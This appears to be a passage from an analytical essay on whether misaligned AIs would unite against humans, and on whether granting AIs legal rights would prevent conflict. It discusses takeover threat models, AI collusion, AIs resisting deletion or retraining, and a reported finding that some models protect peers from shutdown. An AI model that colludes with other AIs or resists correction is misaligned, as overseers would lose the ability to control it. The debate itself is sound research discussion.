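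Kokotajlo replied that horses lost in large part because they coordinated poorly. He said they could have united to crush humans in prehistory, or gone on strike in the 1900s, but weren't smart enough, and that humans are just as bad at coordination compared with AIs. He agreed that building the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only if humans use it to align the AIs or limit what they can do.

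Kokotajlo didn't think it mattered much that AIs would begin as servants, and he illustrated this with a story. European explorers reach the island of Atlantis in 1500. Cliffs protect it from invasion, so Europeans can land only with permission. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers, but they forbid their own people to learn European languages or ideas. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run almost the entire economy. He found it very implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though every European arrived to serve them.

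The story is a good argument against the view that gradual integration is enough to keep humans in control. It is a weaker argument about where the main division would run. The Atlanteans' laws make the division between them and Europeans unusually sharp, since no Atlantean can understand what Europeans say to one another. Even then, an English faction and a Spanish faction might each seize part of the island with Atlantean supporters, and the Atlanteans would lose control without the Europeans having acted together.

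Hanson's point about service applies most to the start of a conflict, when each AI depends on particular people. Kokotajlo's question about who is voted off next concerns a later stage, and his forecast includes an early period of mixed factions. His argument gives humans good reason to distrust misaligned partners, but doesn't show that those partners would unite with one another at the start.

### Humans on both sides

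Hanson has also accused people who worry about AI risk of "othering" the AIs, or fearing them as an alien group mainly because they are different. Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the charge seriously but replies that some differences are worth fearing. If Bob differs from you in liking murder, for example, it makes sense to worry when he gets power. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours because training will fit them for jobs in the human economy. He also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that laws will keep protecting humans when AIs have most of the hard power. These are good reasons to think AIs could be dangerous, but dangerous AIs would not necessarily ally with each other.

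Matthew Barnett made a similar point in a comment on the essay. He wrote that smart people could in principle unite and defeat everyone else, but they don't, partly because they don't see themselves as a group and have little to gain from acting as one. He expects the same of AIs. If a developer trains one AI to catch deception in others, that AI has no strong reason to join a deceiver just because both are AIs.

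The comparison with smart people leaves out some of what might unite AIs. AIs are clearly distinct from humans, and they share at least one threat, which is that humans could shut them down. Smart people don't face a common threat like that. They also aren't a clearly defined group, because intelligence varies by degree, and most of them have friends and relatives outside the group. But Barnett is right that belonging to the same category isn't itself a motive, and defenders of the alliance argument often write as if it were.

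In another exchange, Barnett said that future conflicts were more likely to be between AIs, with humans split between the sides, than between AIs and humans. The person he was debating agreed that a rogue AI might well look for human allies, such as an AI that escapes from OpenAI and sides with North Korea. Humans' existing conflicts make it harder for them to refuse such an AI collectively. But the same person warned that the AIs that hadn't gone rogue might also be misaligned, and might not much care which side won. Someone replying to Barnett's comment on Carlsmith's essay argued that the alternatives to a united AI front would "look functionally the same for us" unless many AIs were robustly aligned.

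A rough calculation supports this warning. Suppose two evenly matched countries go to war, each relying on its own AI, and the winning side's AI then controls everything. Each AI has an independent 50% chance of being misaligned. There is then a 50% chance that the winner's AI is misaligned and humans in both countries lose control. An alliance between the AIs would require both to be misaligned, which has only a 25% chance. A war with humans on both sides can therefore disempower humanity even when no AI alliance could have formed.

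The calculation assumes a war that ends in total victory, and Barnett doesn't think misaligned AIs would usually cause one. He attributes war mostly to the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to join society and campaign for legal rights rather than overthrow governments by force. Such a campaign would probably have human supporters as well as opponents, so the division would be ideological. The campaign could also give AIs with unrelated goals a common cause (see *How humans treat AI systems, and shared grievance*).

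### Natural lines and arbitrary ones

In the 2025 discussion of MIRI's essay *The Problem*, participants disagreed about whether AIs against humans is a more natural division than any other. One critic compared an AI takeover to a plot by millions of lawyers and accountants, who could write contracts that transferred all their clients' money to themselves. The critic said that in practice they settle for good fees and a little protectionism, because that is far safer and takes less coordination. A defender of the essay answered that taking everything would be much less dangerous for the lawyers if they outnumbered everyone else by several million, thought faster and had military supremacy.

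The critic replied that lawyers weren't about to rob green-eyed people with January birthdays and names beginning with A, either. The defender agreed that such a plot would be unnatural, but said that people do sometimes agree to gang up on a subgroup for their mutual benefit. This is more likely when the group is an obvious target and its members can't organise a response. The defender thought humans would fit that description, especially if AIs typically wanted different things from people and came to power during an upheaval like colonialism or the industrial revolution.

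The defender was right that some divisions are much more obvious than others, but green-eyed people with January birthdays are a weak comparison. The alliance argument works only if the division between AIs and humans is more compelling than the one between the United States and China, which already determines who gets chips and whose networks an AI defends.

Another participant cited slavery as a case in which one group legally robbed another. The critic replied that this happened because enslaved Africans were outside the system of property rights, "owned, not owners". That reply helps the defender, since it shows how law can turn a difference between groups into the most important division in a society. The law now treats AIs as property, so A and B have the same legal position, however little else they have in common.

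A third possibility in the discussion was that the main division would be among humans. One participant feared that a small elite would use AI to dispossess everyone else, as English landowners did when they enclosed land that villagers had lived off. The critic found this quite plausible, but said it was a very different danger from a conflict between AIs and humans. The AIs could be perfectly aligned with their owners, and most people would still lose.

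### Whether current models favour other AIs

Experiments published in 2026 give only weak evidence that models side with other AIs because they are AIs, even though some models protect their peers from shutdown. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between recipients by choosing one of 13 options, where 7 was neutral and lower numbers favoured their own group. When one group's gain equalled the other's loss, agents averaged 4.2, compared with about 6.9 when both recipients belonged to the same group. When the researchers told agents that the other group was human, the average was 6.7 and the bias disappeared, but it returned if the researchers planted a false belief that the humans weren't real. The agents therefore discriminated more readily against AIs with a different arbitrary label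 than against people. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) found that eight models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithms more often, sometimes even when the human had a much better record. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an earlier study in which five models generally preferred AI-written descriptions to human ones, and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. However, a model can like an AI's prose or trust its forecasts without being loyal to it. The main results on trust and writing also come from older models, and the agents that divided points had nothing at risk.

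### What would sharpen or blur the line

Humans will partly decide how important the division between AIs and humans becomes. Giving all AIs the same legal status makes it more important. If no AI can own anything or challenge its own deletion, separate misaligned systems face the same obstacle in every country, and any change in the law affects them all. They would have less in common if the rules for each system depended on its record and its work.

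Shutdown rules that cover all AIs have a stronger effect. If a government suspends every AI whenever one of them attacks, B can't avoid being suspended for A's attack by staying out of it. If the government suspended only the systems involved, B would be safer staying out, and might gain A's customers. A general shutdown may still be the right response when nobody can tell which systems are involved, but if governments used it routinely, AIs would learn that humans treat them as one party.

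How fast AIs communicate, and in what form, could deepen the division between AIs and humans even if no one intends it. AIs that can communicate much faster with one another than with people will probably do most of their work with other AIs. If they also use formats that people can't follow, they will have a shared history and ways of settling disputes that include no humans. Requiring AIs to use messages that people can read would slow the AIs down, but people could then take part, and an aligned AI could show people what the other AIs had said.

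Separate ownership, by contrast, could divide the AIs. A's developer profits when A takes business from B, so it has reason to train A to compete with B and look for B's faults. A commenter in the thread on Hanson's post suggested strongly rewarding AIs for defecting on one another, but doubted that developers would do so by default. Such training might produce AIs that betray humans just as readily.

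Partly aligned AIs make the division between AIs and humans less clear, because being an AI doesn't reliably predict which side a system would take. Suppose a misaligned AI needs three partners and can't tell which other AIs would report it. If a fifth of them would, and their choices are independent, it has only about an even chance of approaching three without being reported. It could improve its odds by testing each candidate first, but the tests might also expose it.

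National projects are the least reliable of these influences. A government that builds an AI into its armed forces gives it a practical interest in the country's strength and sets it against the AIs of rival countries. But an AI general may care little about its country's cause. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems use their countries' rivalry as cover for their own alliance.

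## How humans treat AI systems, and shared grievance

Because the law treats AIs as property, neither system A nor system B can own anything, make a contract or challenge its own deletion. Some writers think this shared legal position could unite AIs that otherwise have no reason to help one another. If so, granting AIs some legal rights could make the fourth premise, that AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners, less likely to be true.

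### Resentment and conflicts of interest

One meaning of "grievance" is resentment, the anger of someone who believes that others have wronged them. Resentful people will sometimes accept a loss to hurt whoever wronged them, so a resentful AI might reject a deal that served its goals. Resentment may require feelings, and nobody knows whether AIs have any. An AI might also imitate resentment because it learned from human writing in which servants and slaves rise against their masters.

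The other kind of grievance is a conflict of interest that a rule creates. If any company may delete its AI at will, A stands to lose ratings and B stands to lose theorems, whether or not either minds. Such a conflict can unite rivals even if they have no feelings. Two airlines that compete on every route may campaign together against a fuel tax because it would cut both companies' profits, however their managers felt about it.

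A and B could likewise gain from the same change in the law while caring nothing about each other. That alone doesn't make them allies, since B could let A take all the risks (see *Collective action and the problem of who moves first*). But it gives them a common cause even if their goals differ, and humans could remove much of that cause by changing the law. This argument hardly depends on whether AIs are conscious, though that question matters a great deal to what humans owe them.

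### A prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, Virginia Law Review) makes the most detailed case for AI rights on these grounds. It deals with misaligned AIs of roughly human ability, which might win a war against humans but would risk a lot by starting one.

An "attack" here means an attempt to defeat the other side permanently. For humans, this includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The table shows the payoffs.

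| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AIs get more by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans leave them alone, and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

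Only the ranking of the payoffs matters. That ranking follows from assuming that a successful attacker takes the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games, such as the stag hunt, might describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

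In their view, current law pushes humans towards attacking AI systems. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, and it may delete the old system to make room. The company benefits from the replacement, but everyone is in danger if the old system resists. Threatening to punish the AI for resisting would achieve little, because the AI already expects to be deleted.

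### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

Salib and Goldstein consider a law that would stop companies from deleting AIs or changing their goals without consent, but would still let companies make them work all day on human projects. In their model, AIs get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey under this law and 1,000 if they fight, so they obey. Humans get 3,500 if they exploit the obedient AIs and 3,000 if they leave them alone, so they exploit them, and the result is peace.

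But this peace depends on the numbers. The two sides have 5,000 to divide, and it takes more than 1,000 to satisfy the AIs and more than 3,000 to satisfy humans. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, they would have only 3,999 to divide, which is too little to satisfy both. The peace also requires humans to keep exploiting the AIs. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs would do better to attack, since they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000.

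The AIs would also have trouble trusting that such a right would last. Any protection it gave them would come at humans' expense, so humans would always be tempted to withdraw it. The temptation would be greatest if humans expected AIs to become much stronger, an expectation that is also one of the main causes of conflict in Goldstein's theory of war.

### How repeated trade could keep the peace

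Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract can't guarantee peace directly, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing time in exchange for help with a vaccine.

The other two rights make contracts worth having. Without property rights, an AI's owner could confiscate whatever it earned. Without the right to sue, humans could threaten to destroy an AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets, until foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese.

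In their model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000, but it can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, so an AI that expects at least that many trades does better by keeping the peace. This assumes that humans still have something to sell. An AI short of chips might pay people in electricity to maintain its servers, but one short of electricity would do better to seize the power stations.

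Even with 1,667 or more expected trades, war is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. An AI expecting 1,667 trades would prefer to trade only if it were about 99.9 percent sure that humans wouldn't attack. It would need to be 50 percent sure if it expected 2,000 trades, and 20 percent sure if it expected 3,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting rights early, while AIs are still too weak to attack. Humans would be giving up work they could have taken by force, which would be evidence of their intentions.

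The model also gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting the future would generally just mean that peace needs more trades. But if each trade has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected total never reaches 5,000. At one trade a day, that is about a 20 percent chance each year that trade ends. An AI whose developer might replace it within months faces a much higher risk, so contract rights would do little for it without firm protection from deletion.

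A more serious problem is that the model treats victory as a one-time gain. An AI that had defeated humans would keep using their chips and power plants. If it could produce 4 with them in the time it takes to complete a trade worth 3, trade would never become the better option. Rights can prevent war only if the AI gains more from dealing with humans than from running their property itself, after allowing for the risk and damage of war (see *Taking from humans compared with trading with them*).

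### Several AIs instead of one

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player. They suggest this may be realistic, because copies of the first human-level AI could act as one and discourage investment in other AIs. That looks unlikely, with three developers leading the field in late 2026.

With several AIs, each would gain less from an attack but might also trade less often. If ten AIs split the 5,000 from a successful attack, each would get 500, and could earn more than that from just 167 trades with humans. This assumes that each could trade as often as the single AI in the model. If the ten competed for the same human customers, each would take about as long to earn 500 as the single AI would to earn 5,000.

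The model assumes that an attack ends all trade, but A and B could keep trading with each other after defeating humans. If only one in ten of A's trades were with humans, A would need to expect nearly 17,000 trades before the human ones were worth 5,000. At first, human courts would also enforce contracts between AIs, so a revolt would put those contracts at risk too. That deterrent would disappear once AIs had reliable property rules of their own (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*).

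Rights would also give each AI something to protect from the others. If A owned chips and had paying customers, a revolt by B would put them at risk, so A would have reason to report B's plans. Under current law A has no property to lose. Humans wouldn't have to satisfy every AI for this to work, since a single informer with good evidence can expose a plot. But lawful contracts could help plotters hide, because A and B would have an innocent reason to exchange messages, money and computing power.

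### Barnett's view and the objections to it

In an online discussion, Matthew Barnett rejected the arguments that AIs would unite because they could merge, were copies of one another or used the same decision theory. But he considered shared grievances a significant issue, especially if the legal system excluded AIs. He thought humans could solve it by giving AIs legal rights, which would lessen their motive to revolt, and he expected people to look for such a solution, mainly out of self-interest.

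Barnett is probably right that rights would weaken the common cause, but rights could also make AIs richer and more powerful. An AI gains by joining an alliance when its expected winnings, *p* × *s* × *V*, exceed *T*, the value of continuing to deal with humans. Rights increase *T*, but wealth can increase *p*, the chance of success. If rights raised *T* by 50 percent and the new wealth raised *p* from 40 to 60 percent, both sides of the comparison would grow by half, and the AI would be as tempted to join as before.

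Salib and Goldstein reply that this danger is limited to AIs of middling power. Weaker ones couldn't threaten humanity even with some money, and much stronger ones would win with or without rights. They consider conflict with those in between practically certain without rights, so rights would at worst delay it. This reply depends on how well the prisoner's dilemma describes the situation. An AI without rights might have stayed obedient for years because it couldn't find trustworthy allies, and in that case wealth could give it an opportunity it would never otherwise have had.

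Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. AIs couldn't improve themselves without human oversight or buy weapons or political influence, and they might have to report what they used their computing power for. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, to make a takeover less valuable. These measures make sense against a single AI. With several AIs, however, every restriction would apply to all of them and the chip system would threaten them all, so rules strict enough to be safe would leave part of the shared grievance in place.

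Another objection is that an AI that wants everything won't be satisfied with a share. One of Barnett's critics argued that an AI that wants paperclips could make more of them if it could own property, and more still if it could also start pandemics. The critic compared granting AIs property rights so that they would stop deceiving people to giving burglars money so that they wouldn't have to pick locks. Barnett answered that an AI of roughly human ability would get more paperclips by buying them than by committing crimes, for which humans might imprison or deactivate it. His answer is convincing while humans can still catch and punish an offender. Rights give an AI more to lose but don't change what it wants, so they deter it only if it thinks it might fail.

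Humans might also take back the rights they had granted AIs. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because governments benefit from their business. But their model fixes the reward for attacking at 5,000, whereas in reality the AIs' savings would grow with every trade, so humans would have more to gain by seizing them. A second critic asked Barnett to imagine AIs acquiring more than 95 percent of all capital within a few years without any say in politics. Governments might well tax or confiscate that capital, the critic argued, but giving AIs a real say might mean abandoning the principle of one person, one vote. Barnett agreed that this was a problem and found it a much better argument for expecting a sudden takeover than the others he was answering.

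Salib and Goldstein expect humans to unite and override AI rights after a frightening incident, such as a failed takeover. They mean this to reassure people who fear that the rights would be irreversible, but it should worry an AI that has done nothing wrong. That AI could lose its property because another AI attacked, just as it could be suspended under a general shutdown.

Concessions can reward threats. If humans grant rights because AIs have resisted shutdown, other AIs learn that resistance works, and the ones that resisted can come back later with larger demands. Granting rights early largely avoids this problem, because AIs that can't yet threaten anyone can't extort concessions. But voters and companies would have to give something up before they saw any danger.

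### Rights only for AIs that behave well

Humans could offer rights only to AIs with a good record, which might divide the AIs or give those left out a stronger grievance. Ancient Rome tried something similar when many of its Italian allies revolted in 91 BC. The rebels were separate peoples with their own governments, and on the usual account their main common grievance was that Rome denied them citizenship. The next year Rome offered citizenship to communities that had stayed loyal, and it soon extended the offer to many rebels. This helped break up the revolt, although the Samnites fought on. But it also rewarded the rebels for using force, since Rome had refused the same demand in peacetime.

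Suppose ten AIs have even odds of overthrowing humanity and would divide a prize of 500 equally. Joining is worth 25 to each, so if peace under human control is worth only 10, they all join. Now suppose humans give five of them rights that make peace worth 40. Those five drop out and have good reason to help stop the rest. The other five would now get 100 each if they won, so they would still revolt if their odds were better than 10 percent. If they also lost business to the favoured five, so that peace was worth only 5 to them, they would revolt at anything above 5 percent. Humans would face a smaller alliance that was willing to take much greater risks.

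The policy is therefore safest if the favoured AIs are strong enough to make a revolt hopeless, and if those left out can still earn rights. Those rights have to depend on conduct rather than on an AI's real goals, because a misaligned AI could pass a test of its goals only by hiding them. Penalties also have to be gradual, because an AI that loses everything after one offence has no reason to avoid committing more.

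A rule based on conduct would also give rights to some misaligned AIs. Salib and Goldstein could accept this, because their argument relies on how AIs respond to incentives, not on the AIs' values. But an AI that was waiting to grow stronger would behave just as well as one that was content to trade, so humans couldn't tell from a good record which of the two would remain peaceful once it was rich.

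### Commitments and opposition by late 2026

By late 2026, AI developers had made some promises to their models, but these fell well short of legal rights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before retiring them. In January 2026 it published a constitution for its model Claude, which describes the values it wants Claude to have and which it also uses in training. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally. In that passage Anthropic also apologises for any unnecessary burdens it places on Claude if Claude is one. According to *The AI Welfare Movement’s Uncertainty Principle*, Anthropic attributes its shortcomings to "competition,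 time and resource constraints, and scientific immaturity".

In Salib and Goldstein's terms, these commitments are closer to a right not to be harmed than to a right to trade, so they would do little to prevent a conflict. Preserving a model's weights makes retirement reversible, which could matter to an AI that expected someone to run it again, but B can't prove theorems while its weights are in storage. Claude also can't sue Anthropic for breaking its promise, and the promise doesn't cover other companies' models.

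Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, thinks showing concern for AI models is dangerous. He maintains that AIs aren't conscious, and that one trained to believe it might be conscious could act as if it were entitled to freedom and become impossible to control. An AI without feelings could therefore behave like a resentful person, and if several developers trained their models this way, separate AIs might make similar demands. But a model trained to expect fair treatment might be less likely to resist. Experiments could compare the two kinds of training, for example by testing how each model responds to shutdown.

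In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting personhood to frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They doubt that current systems are conscious, and think that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the systems increasingly work in swarms. They also object to the kind of legal personhood that companies have, which is the model for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, and recommend keeping AIs under the control of natural persons. Swarms are also a practical problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because a court would have to decide which of a million copies owned the property or had broken the contract.

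In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce, so enough happy AIs could outweigh humanity. His warning is a good reason to examine the motives of people who favour AI rights, but it doesn't rebut arguments for those rights based on human safety. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion of his article, one commenter objected that impartial utilitarianism would also have required slave owners to give up their slaves, and that the owners would have disliked that conclusion too.

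Others take the comparison with slavery or empire more seriously. The Irish Times' *Anthropic wants us to be kind to our chatbots. This raises questions* (2026) asks whether an AI company would become "a kind of benevolent slave owner" if its chatbots became conscious. Degroot (2026), in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, argues that exploiting increasingly capable machines disturbingly echoes imperialism and colonialism, and that humanity should align itself with AIs' needs as well. If many people came to agree, AIs with a grievance would have human supporters. *Sympathy for the Model, or Welfare Concerns as Takeover Risk*, a post on LessWrong, treats such sympathy as a danger in itself.

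Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. A company might, for instance, blame its AI for an accident and leave the victims to sue a system with no money. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping developers liable for what their AIs do, but developers would then want more control over those AIs, including the power to shut them down.

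Several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI, according to Heather Alexander's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers), which argues for keeping the option open. Such a ban applies to every AI, whatever its record. A state that adopted one couldn't let an AI own a reward for exposing a plot, although human trustees might still hold money on its behalf, as Redwood Research has proposed.
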